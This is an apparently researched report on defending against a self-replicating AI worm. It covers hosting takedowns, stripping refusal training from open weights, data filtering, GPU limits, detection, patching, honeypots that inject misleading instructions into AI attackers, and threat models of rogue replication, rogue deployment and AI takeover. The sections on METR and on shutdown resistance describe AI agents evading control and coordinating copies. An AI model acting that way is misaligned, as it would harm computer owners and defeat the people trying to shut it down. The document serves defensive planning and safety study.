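Most people get open-weight models from a few hosting sites, chiefly Hugging Face. A site can delete a model, monitor downloads or require people to identify themselves before downloading. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes these sites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control after a release. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, helped write the framework, so this is partly a developer's account of what it can no longer control itself.

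Deleting a published model rarely takes it out of circulation. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded copies elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*. A worm's author would probably use a model that had been public for months and copied far more widely. If the worm carried its own copy of the model, deleting every public copy would not slow it.

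Developers have more control before they publish the weights. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A delay like this gives defenders time to use the new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it. It is unlikely to achieve much more, since open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

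Restricting open-weight models would also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its own systems in July 2026, it first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and finished in hours work that would usually take days. GLM-5.2 is also the model that spread across the test machines in Anthropic's experiments.

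### Safeguards built in before release

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. Rewarding the model for complying brought its refusal rate close to zero and preserved its abilities. The original model never refused in the researchers' hacking tests, so this step was unnecessary for hacking.

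They then trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles to see how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it got through none of five simulated networks without hints. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set, and thought that needing so many attempts would deter attackers who wanted to stay unnoticed. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

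Guan and colleagues dispute this way of measuring the risk, arguing that earlier evaluations gave the model too little supporting software to show what it could do. Their worm spread through most of the Toronto network using an off-the-shelf model with no further training. Wallace and colleagues had listed their simple software as a limitation. They blamed most failures on poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which better software can partly correct, rather than on a lack of hacking skill.

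The two results are not directly comparable, because the networks differed and every machine on the Toronto network had a planted weakness. But they show a problem with any test done before release. Other people can keep improving the software around a model for years, and the developer cannot withdraw the released weights if a later test goes badly.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start is more promising. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to dangerous biology from their training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter discarded 8 to 9 percent of the documents without measured harm to other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens meant to restore that knowledge, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added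 after training.

That is a modest obstacle in absolute terms, since the retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble collecting good training data. The biology dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost their creators more than $200,000.

Newer studies support filtering training data, though mostly on small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering weakened the unwanted ability more in larger models than in smaller ones. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers could use the excluded material during training to make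 a model harder to retrain on that subject.

Filtering would probably work less well for hacking than for biology, because much of what a hacker knows is ordinary programming and system administration, which developers want their models to learn. The models whose training data had been filtered for dangerous biology could also still use such information when the researchers put it in the prompt. This matters a lot for an AI worm, because Guan and colleagues credit much of their worm's success to software that gave a small model the facts it lacked. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, made supplied information harder to use. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

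Even a perfect safeguard would protect only future models. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself from Canada to India, is already on an unknown number of computers.

### Limits built into graphics cards

Programs use a graphics card through its driver, so the card's maker could in principle write a driver that slows certain kinds of work. NVIDIA tried this in February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for cards. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half.

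AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners would have to hack only one driver to remove the Ethereum mining limit from every affected card. According to TechPowerUp, an NVIDIA spokesman replied that the limit did not depend on the driver alone and that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing it.

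The following month, NVIDIA accidentally removed the limit by releasing a driver that contained code meant for internal development. It restored the limit in a later version, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. NVIDIA also extended the limit to three other models, but only on newly made cards, according to its *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Programmers soon got mining back to 70 percent of full speed. After about a year, the mining company NiceHash reached 100 percent on at least one model, the RTX 3080 Ti, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080 Ti*. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that later in 2022 NiceHash said every card in the series ran at 90 or 100 percent.

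A limit on language models would be harder to design than a limit on mining. Ethereum mining used a single algorithm with recognisable features, while a language model does much the same arithmetic as other neural networks, including those that sharpen the picture in games. The driver could not easily tell a worm's model from an identical one the owner had installed. A worm with full control of a computer would also control its driver.

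If such a limit did work and halved the speed of every language model, a worm that spent nearly all its time waiting for its model would double every six days instead of every three. Defenders would then have 8.7 days instead of 4.3 to clean or disconnect each machine. But a year's shipments replace only about a quarter of the desktop cards in use, so most cards would still lack the limit after a year. Owners who run models themselves would also have the same reason to remove the limit as the miners had.

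The best-known current proposal for controls on chips is the US Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version in the House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would require a way to check whether an exported chip had been illegally diverted. Exporters might use site inspections, company declarations or signals that reveal the chip's location. This version covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, exempts chips inside the United States, and does not direct the government to require a kill switch. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act's supporters say they never intended it to cover gaming cards.

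Congress may include the act in this year's defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The semiconductor industry's association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Whether tracking is feasible matters for smuggling but hardly at all for worms, because even if Congress extended the act to gaming cards, a location signal would show where a card was but not what it was running.

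Researchers have also proposed encrypting a model's parameters so that the model runs only on a graphics card with the right key. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this for models as large as the leading ones. Encryption would also not stop anyone from running the unencrypted models already in circulation.

### Detecting infected computers

The traces that the Toronto prototype left on its network may help little against another worm. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the prototype no means of hiding, partly to make it less useful to criminals, and they warn that an attacker could use the same kind of reasoning to avoid detection.

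Some signs would be harder to avoid. A worm that runs its own model needs several gigabytes of video memory and keeps the graphics card busy. If it failed as often as the Toronto worm, it would also leave traces of many failed attacks on other machines. But playing a game or running a personal language model also keeps a card busy, so a detector that relied on this sign would raise many false alarms.

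Even a small rate of false alarms causes trouble when infections are rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 computers is infected, and that a detector catches 99 percent of infected computers but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of clean ones. Among a million computers, 100 are infected, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1 percent of the 999,900 clean computers, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

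99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98 percent,

or about 1 in 100. An internet provider that disconnected all 10,098 customers would cut off about a hundred innocent households for every infected one. If half of them called the help desk, as in the Mirai study, it would have to answer about 5,000 calls to deal with 99 infections.

The same detector becomes more useful as the worm spreads.

| Infected computers | Real alarms per million computers | False alarms per million computers | Share of alarms that are real |
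|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 1 in 2 |

A worm that doubled every three days would take about 20 days to spread from 1 computer in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Waiting for the alarms to become trustworthy would therefore let the outbreak grow a hundredfold. In the worm's first month, infections would be rarer than in any row of the table. With 1,000 infections among 193 million computers, only about 1 alarm in 2,000 would be real.

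A second detector would help if its mistakes had different causes from the first's. In that case, applying one of the same quality to the 10,098 suspects would leave 98 infected computers and about 100 clean ones, so roughly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. It would help much less if both detectors reacted to the same harmless behaviour, such as an owner running a language model. Providers could also respond to a first alarm with a milder step than disconnection, such as watching that connection more closely.

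### Dividing networks and limiting access

Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small sections with few connections between them. Their own test network was not divided this way. They also recommend "zero trust", under which a computer must prove its identity and access rights with every request, even from inside the network. Both are standard security practice, but nobody appears to have published a test of an AI worm on a network that uses them.

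Dividing a network into sections would probably limit how far an AI worm could spread more than how fast it spread at first. A worm like Code Red slows down when targets are scarce because it spends its time searching for them. The Toronto worm spent most of its time reasoning about each target, so it might spread through a small section almost as quickly as through a large network. It would then run out of machines to infect unless it could cross into another section.

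Blocking the connections between sections can also stop an outbreak. If each infected machine infects an average of 0.5 others in its own section and 0.6 elsewhere, the reproduction number is 1.1 and the worm spreads. Without the connections between sections, it would be 0.5 and the worm would die out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar example with two groups of AI agents that pass malicious instructions to each other. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, but together they had a reproduction number of 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside contact and limiting how long the instructions persisted reduced it to 0.381. Matsuoka chose these figures for illustration, so they don't show how large the effect would be in practice.

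The Toronto worm also used passwords to spread between machines, and these attacks usually depended on finding the right password on a different computer. Using a different password for each machine would therefore block many of these attacks, as would resetting passwords promptly after a break-in. Defenders would also have to delete any login keys the worm had added, because it could use them to return without a password.

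Giving each account only the access it needs, known as least privilege, would limit what the worm could do with a stolen account. It would be less effective at stopping the worm from copying itself. Guan and colleagues required their worm to gain administrator rights to show that it could carry out a multi-step attack, but they note that it did not strictly need those rights to spread.

These measures suit organisations with technical staff better than households. Few people divide their home network into sections, and many use one account for everything on a gaming computer. Router makers could help by blocking connections between home devices by default, though this would interfere with printers, speakers and games that need those connections.

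### Patching faster than the worm spreads

The growth equation gives a rough idea of how fast patching would have to be. Suppose that owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every H days, and that the worm's doubling time is D days when they begin. Assume also that nobody cleans the infected machines and that only a small share of the vulnerable ones are infected. The worm's growth rate starts at ln 2 ÷ D and halves every H days, because its attacks succeed half as often. Adding up the growth over all future time gives

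total growth factor = e^(H ÷ D).

How far a worm that doubles every three days would spread depends heavily on H. If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every week, an outbreak of 1,000 machines would grow about tenfold and level off at roughly 10,000. If they take 16 days to fix half, about as long as most owners took after Code Red, it would level off at around 200,000. At 30 days it could reach 22 million, if the worm could find that many vulnerable machines.

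Patching alone could therefore contain a slow worm, even without the cleaning that earlier estimates relied on. But the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that owners fix everything the worm could exploit on each machine and that nobody discovers new flaws in the meantime. Many weaknesses in the Toronto network were mistakes such as default passwords, which software updates don't correct.

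Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, or roughly 1,400 of those recorded in 2026, so defenders have a more manageable task if they can tell which flaws attackers will choose.

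The 1.4 percent figure may be a poor guide to which flaws an AI worm would choose. Human attackers concentrate on flaws worth the effort of writing an exploit, while a worm using stolen computing power could try obscure ones too. Publishing an exploit also seems to make the worm's work easier. Of the three Toronto machines with recent flaws, the worm had public instructions for two. It succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those two and 13 of 27 on the third. The flaws differed in difficulty, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

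Defenders can also use AI to look for weaknesses in their own networks and to check that a patch works before installing it. Guan and colleagues recommend both, but point out that finding flaws is of little use to an organisation that cannot fix them quickly.

### Decoys for AI agents

A decoy, or honeypot, is a computer or service that exists only to attract attackers. Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because ordinary users have no reason to connect to one, so almost any contact is suspicious. They can also exploit the fact that language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read.

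Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, tested Mantis, a system that offers fake vulnerable services and puts text in their responses to mislead the attacking model, for example by drawing it into an endless task. In their experiments, Mantis defeated AI attackers using models from 2024 more than 95 percent of the time, but newer models may be harder to mislead. Mantis can also break into the attacking machine, but in a worm attack that machine would belong to another victim, so breaking into it raises the same legal problems as releasing a counter-worm.

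Decoys can also show whether AI agents are attacking computers. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research put decoy servers on the public internet and used hidden instructions and response times to distinguish language models from other attackers. In about three months, they recorded more than eight million attempted attacks and identified eight possible AI agents.

An AI worm's slowness would make decoys more valuable, because each decoy could waste hundreds of the worm's requests to its model. If half of the targets the worm found were decoys and it spent as long on them as on real computers, its doubling time would rise from three days to six. Reaching that proportion across the internet would take an enormous number of decoys, but it is realistic inside a company's network. No published study appears to have tested decoys against a self-spreading AI worm.

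### Which controls need a central API or a command channel?

The table lists the main controls discussed so far. Those marked "Neither" could affect a worm that runs its own model and receives no instructions from anyone.

| Control | Who can use it | What it needs | Main weakness against an AI worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests, limiting their rate, closing accounts | AI companies | Central API | No effect on a worm with its own model |
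| Seizing servers, sinkholing domains | Police, courts, domain registries | Command channel | Copies can spread without instructions |
| Redirecting a peer-to-peer network | Researchers, police | Command channel | The copies may not exchange messages |
| Sending a removal command or update | Police, or whoever holds the signing key | Command channel | The worm may not accept commands |
| Deleting the model from hosting sites | Hosting companies | Neither | Copies persist, and the worm can carry its own |
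| Filtering training data | Model developers | Neither | Protects only future models, which can still use information supplied to them |
| Limits in drivers or chips | Card makers, governments | Neither | Current proposals leave out home cards |
| Antivirus and removal tools | Microsoft, security companies | Neither | Need a reliable way to recognise the worm |
| Cutting off infected customers | Internet providers | Neither | Providers must first find the infected computers |
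| Blocking addresses, filtering traffic | Internet providers | Neither | The worm may have no stable signature |
| Limiting new connections | Router and software makers | Neither | A slow worm stays under the limit |
| Patching and fixing settings | Software makers, owners | Neither | Owners must fix many different weaknesses |
| Dividing networks, limiting access, resetting passwords | Organisations, owners | Neither | Rare in homes |
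| Decoys | Network operators | Neither | No published test against an AI worm |
| Using an off switch or a flaw in the worm | Whoever finds it | Neither | Depends on luck, and copies may differ |
| Arresting the author, seizing the profits | Police | Neither | Does not stop existing copies |
| Releasing a counter-worm | Nobody, legally, in many countries | Neither | Could damage computers and disrupt networks |

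## What would follow if the worm could not be eradicated?

Defenders would probably have to live with the worm, as they did with Conficker, which still infected nearly a million computers almost six years after it appeared. An AI worm confined to home computers could do serious damage without threatening society as a whole. It would threaten society if its copies grew much more capable, took over systems that people depend on and no longer needed people to keep their hardware running. The American research organisation RAND has studied three drastic ways to stop an AI that dangerous, but none of them suits a worm scattered across people's homes.

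### When would it become a threat to society?

If defenders cleaned infected machines a little too slowly to eradicate the worm, infections would level off at some share of the vulnerable computers. The harm would depend on what the copies did. They could steal passwords, encrypt files for ransom or flood websites with traffic, as existing botnets do.

A lingering AI worm would be harder to outlast than Conficker, because it could exploit new flaws as well as old ones. Owners would have to install each patch quickly for as long as any copies survived.

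Those costs are far below the danger that RAND considered. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, suggests that an AI threatening humanity's survival might be closely tied into important systems, able to function without human maintainers, and have goals that lead it to harm people on a large scale. A worm on gaming computers, however, would depend on their owners to pay for electricity and replace broken parts.

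The worm could become more dangerous over time. Small models keep improving, so the same graphics cards will be able to run more capable ones. Anthropic has also suggested that AI models spreading across cheap devices might find ways to reach processors in data centres, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The worm would then have far more computing power, but it would be running on machines that their operators can switch off.

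A worm can cause a national emergency without a capable AI model. WannaCry disrupted Britain's health service using a fixed exploit and no model. In such an emergency, protecting hospitals and power networks would matter more than finding every infected gaming computer.

### METR's threat model and its later revisions

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has studied this problem since 2023. That July it proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI copies itself, acquires resources and adapts to new challenges, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). One of METR's test tasks was to install GPT-J, an early open-weight model, on a rented server. The AI did not have to steal its own weights or escape from its developer.

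Anthropic's version focused more on exploiting security flaws and deceiving people. But it covered only whether a model could make progress towards surviving when nobody intervened, which is much easier than surviving a determined attempt to shut it down.

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* on METR's blog. Vermeer cites it when describing scenarios in which an AI uses the internet to copy itself around the world and coordinate the copies. METR has since defined rogue replication as an AI's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of people, and to keep anyone from shutting those resources down.

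*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once an AI can reliably copy itself, monitoring a company's API or switching off particular servers no longer stops it, and the copies could hide and keep improving. The point about APIs and servers clearly applies to a worm that runs its own model. There is less evidence that the copies could keep improving. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code but did not train a better model.

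In late 2025, METR judged rogue replication very unlikely over the next six months. It found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR projected that this figure would stay below 20 hours for OpenAI's models over that period, even if progress was fast, and considered that too low for rogue replication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the assessment before METR published it.

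METR expected agents to keep failing most attempts at setting up a language model that keeps working when hardware fails. A worm on home computers would face a similar problem whenever an owner switched one off. METR also noted that agents do worse in messy real situations than on tests. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

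That forecast ran out in spring 2026. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that pace held for a year after the late-2025 test, the length would have doubled three times:

2.7 hours × 2³ = 21.6 hours.

This is slightly above METR's 20 hours but below the threshold for autonomous replication, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts at several weeks. These figures are also for leading models, which are more capable than anything that fits on a home graphics card.

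In 2025 *RepliBench* found that models struggled to pass the identity checks that companies use to verify customers. That would hinder an AI that rents its computers, but a worm that hijacks them has no such checks to pass. The models also struggled to set up agents that would keep running reliably, which would remain a problem on hijacked machines.

METR has since given more attention to AI agents inside the companies that develop them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. A rogue deployment is easier to start than rogue replication because the agents already have access to a company's computers, and easier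 to end because the company can switch those computers off once it finds out.

### Would a rogue AI be impossible to shut down?

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, thinks people will soon have no way of stopping a rogue AI, since it could put copies of its weights on thousands of machines in many countries (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year an AI could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet.

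Other experts are more cautious. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's October experiments with television boxes. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Reuters that, given recent revelations about rogue AI, it was reasonable to consider whether AI models could spread autonomously, but that nobody yet knows how likely it is. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that runaway bots got onto the internet that summer and, in at least one case, coordinated with one another. Such incidents show that developers can lose control of agents, but not whether the agents could survive a sustained effort to remove them.

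The FBI removed the PlugX malware from thousands of computers, so thousands of copies alone would not make an AI worm impossible to remove. But PlugX had a built-in deletion command, which an AI worm might lack.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared Palisade's test systems to "soft jelly". He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new victim would be very noticeable, though sending a model small enough for a home graphics card would be less so.

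But a model that small is also less capable. Air and colleagues acknowledge that a rogue version of a leading model would first have to steal or recreate its weights, and might need specialised hardware. Such hardware is mostly in data centres, where defenders can find someone to switch it off. For now, the AI systems best able to outwit defenders would have fewer places to hide than small models that fit on a home computer. That difference will shrink as small models improve, so Ladish's warning is more convincing about the future than about the present.

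Large numbers of copies would only partly make up for the weakness of each one. Slow home connections would make it hard for gaming computers to work together on one large model. A million copies of a small model could attack many computers at once, but each would still make that model's mistakes.

Other malware would also compete for the same computers. A mining program, for example, may already be using the graphics card, and some malware closes the route it used to get in, as Hajime did with certain ports. This could limit the number of computers an AI worm controlled, though the owners' computers would be infected either way.

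Defenders can use AI too. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, predicts an internet resembling "a complex ecology" of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may need to release agents that act like white blood cells. Defenders could run larger models than the worm could, on hardware they owned or rented. But they would need permission to enter a home computer, and owners who rarely install updates might be unlikely to install a defensive agent either.

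### RAND's last resorts: electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer considers measures with worldwide effects that the United States might take, alone and at short notice, against an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic danger. The most destructive is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing pulses that create high voltages in wires on the ground. The voltages could destroy electronics and damage the power grid, leaving the AI with little or no working hardware.

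How much equipment would fail is very uncertain. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a metal-clad building without windows would reduce its strength tenfold. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 detonations would be needed to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

The detonations would do enormous damage to power and communications, and other nuclear states could mistake them for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. If defenders knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut the power there.

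A pulse would be an especially poor way to stop a worm in people's homes. If a million of the world's roughly 193 million desktop computers with graphics cards were infected, a pulse that reached them all would hit about 192 clean computers for every infected one. Some infected computers might survive if they were switched off or well shielded, and they could start spreading the worm again once people restored the network. By then, the people trying to remove it would have lost much of their own equipment.

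### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI cannot spread or coordinate its copies. The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Authorities could instead disable the root servers, which sit at the top of the domain name system. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most domain name lookups would probably fail after about a day, but software that already knew another computer's numerical address could still connect to it.

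Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks attacking the busiest exchange points could disrupt most traffic, but that it would be impossible to disconnect the internet completely and quickly enough to be useful.

Any successful shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and military operations. Vermeer thinks the first two methods might be feasible for a limited time, though a capable AI could find other routes. Even if these methods worked, they would only contain the AI. People would then have to eradicate it by other means, without using the internet to coordinate.

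This would probably work better against a worm on home computers than against the more capable AI that Vermeer considers, because most homes have no other connection if their provider cuts them off. But owners would lose access to the updates and removal tools they needed, and any surviving copies could start spreading again once the connections returned. Restricting only the infected customers, as some providers already do, would have much the same benefit with far less disruption, if the providers could identify them.

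### Sending AI after the worm

The third option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin", an idea from RAND's Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto computers and use up processing power so that the rogue AI had less. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it.

Digital vermin and a hunter would both have to break into computers and adapt to resistance. The vermin would ideally have an off switch, though the rogue AI might find it and use it against them. A hunter would have to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects the necessary restrictions could leave it too weak to win. But it could draw on whole data centres, while its opponent would have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer considers these AI programs more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative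 and liable to cause new harm if people lost control of them.

Of RAND's options, a hunter comes closest to what defenders would need on home computers, because it could remove the worm and leave the computer working. The conflict between strength and control might also be less severe, since the hunter would face a small model. But the hunter would be a more adaptable counter-worm than Welchia, with the same legal problems and more ways to go wrong. It might also fail to get in if the worm had fixed the weakness it used to enter. Digital vermin would be a poor choice, because they would still leave the owner with a hijacked computer and an overworked graphics card.

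Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as dividing networks into sections, but these are the more realistic choice against a worm in people's homes.

### Planning for a worm with no provider to call

RAND has also rehearsed how the US government might respond to rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for US security, discuss possible responses and recommend one. Such an exercise can reveal disagreements before a crisis, but it is not an official plan and gives nobody the authority to act.

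Air and colleagues note that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability that would require safeguards. Such frameworks can govern how a company tests, protects and releases its own models, but they offer little help once another developer's open-weight model is running on victims' computers.

A plan for that case would have to start with internet providers, software makers and the police. It would need to settle who can order a provider to restrict infected customers, who pays for help desks, and how investigators get permission to act on computers abroad. It would also need ways to share descriptions of the worm as its behaviour changed and for officials to reach one another if their usual networks failed.

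Vermeer argues that governments should arrange such cooperation before a crisis, because it would allow quick local and national responses that no country could organise from scratch in time. A worm that doubles every three days would grow about tenfold with every ten days of delay.
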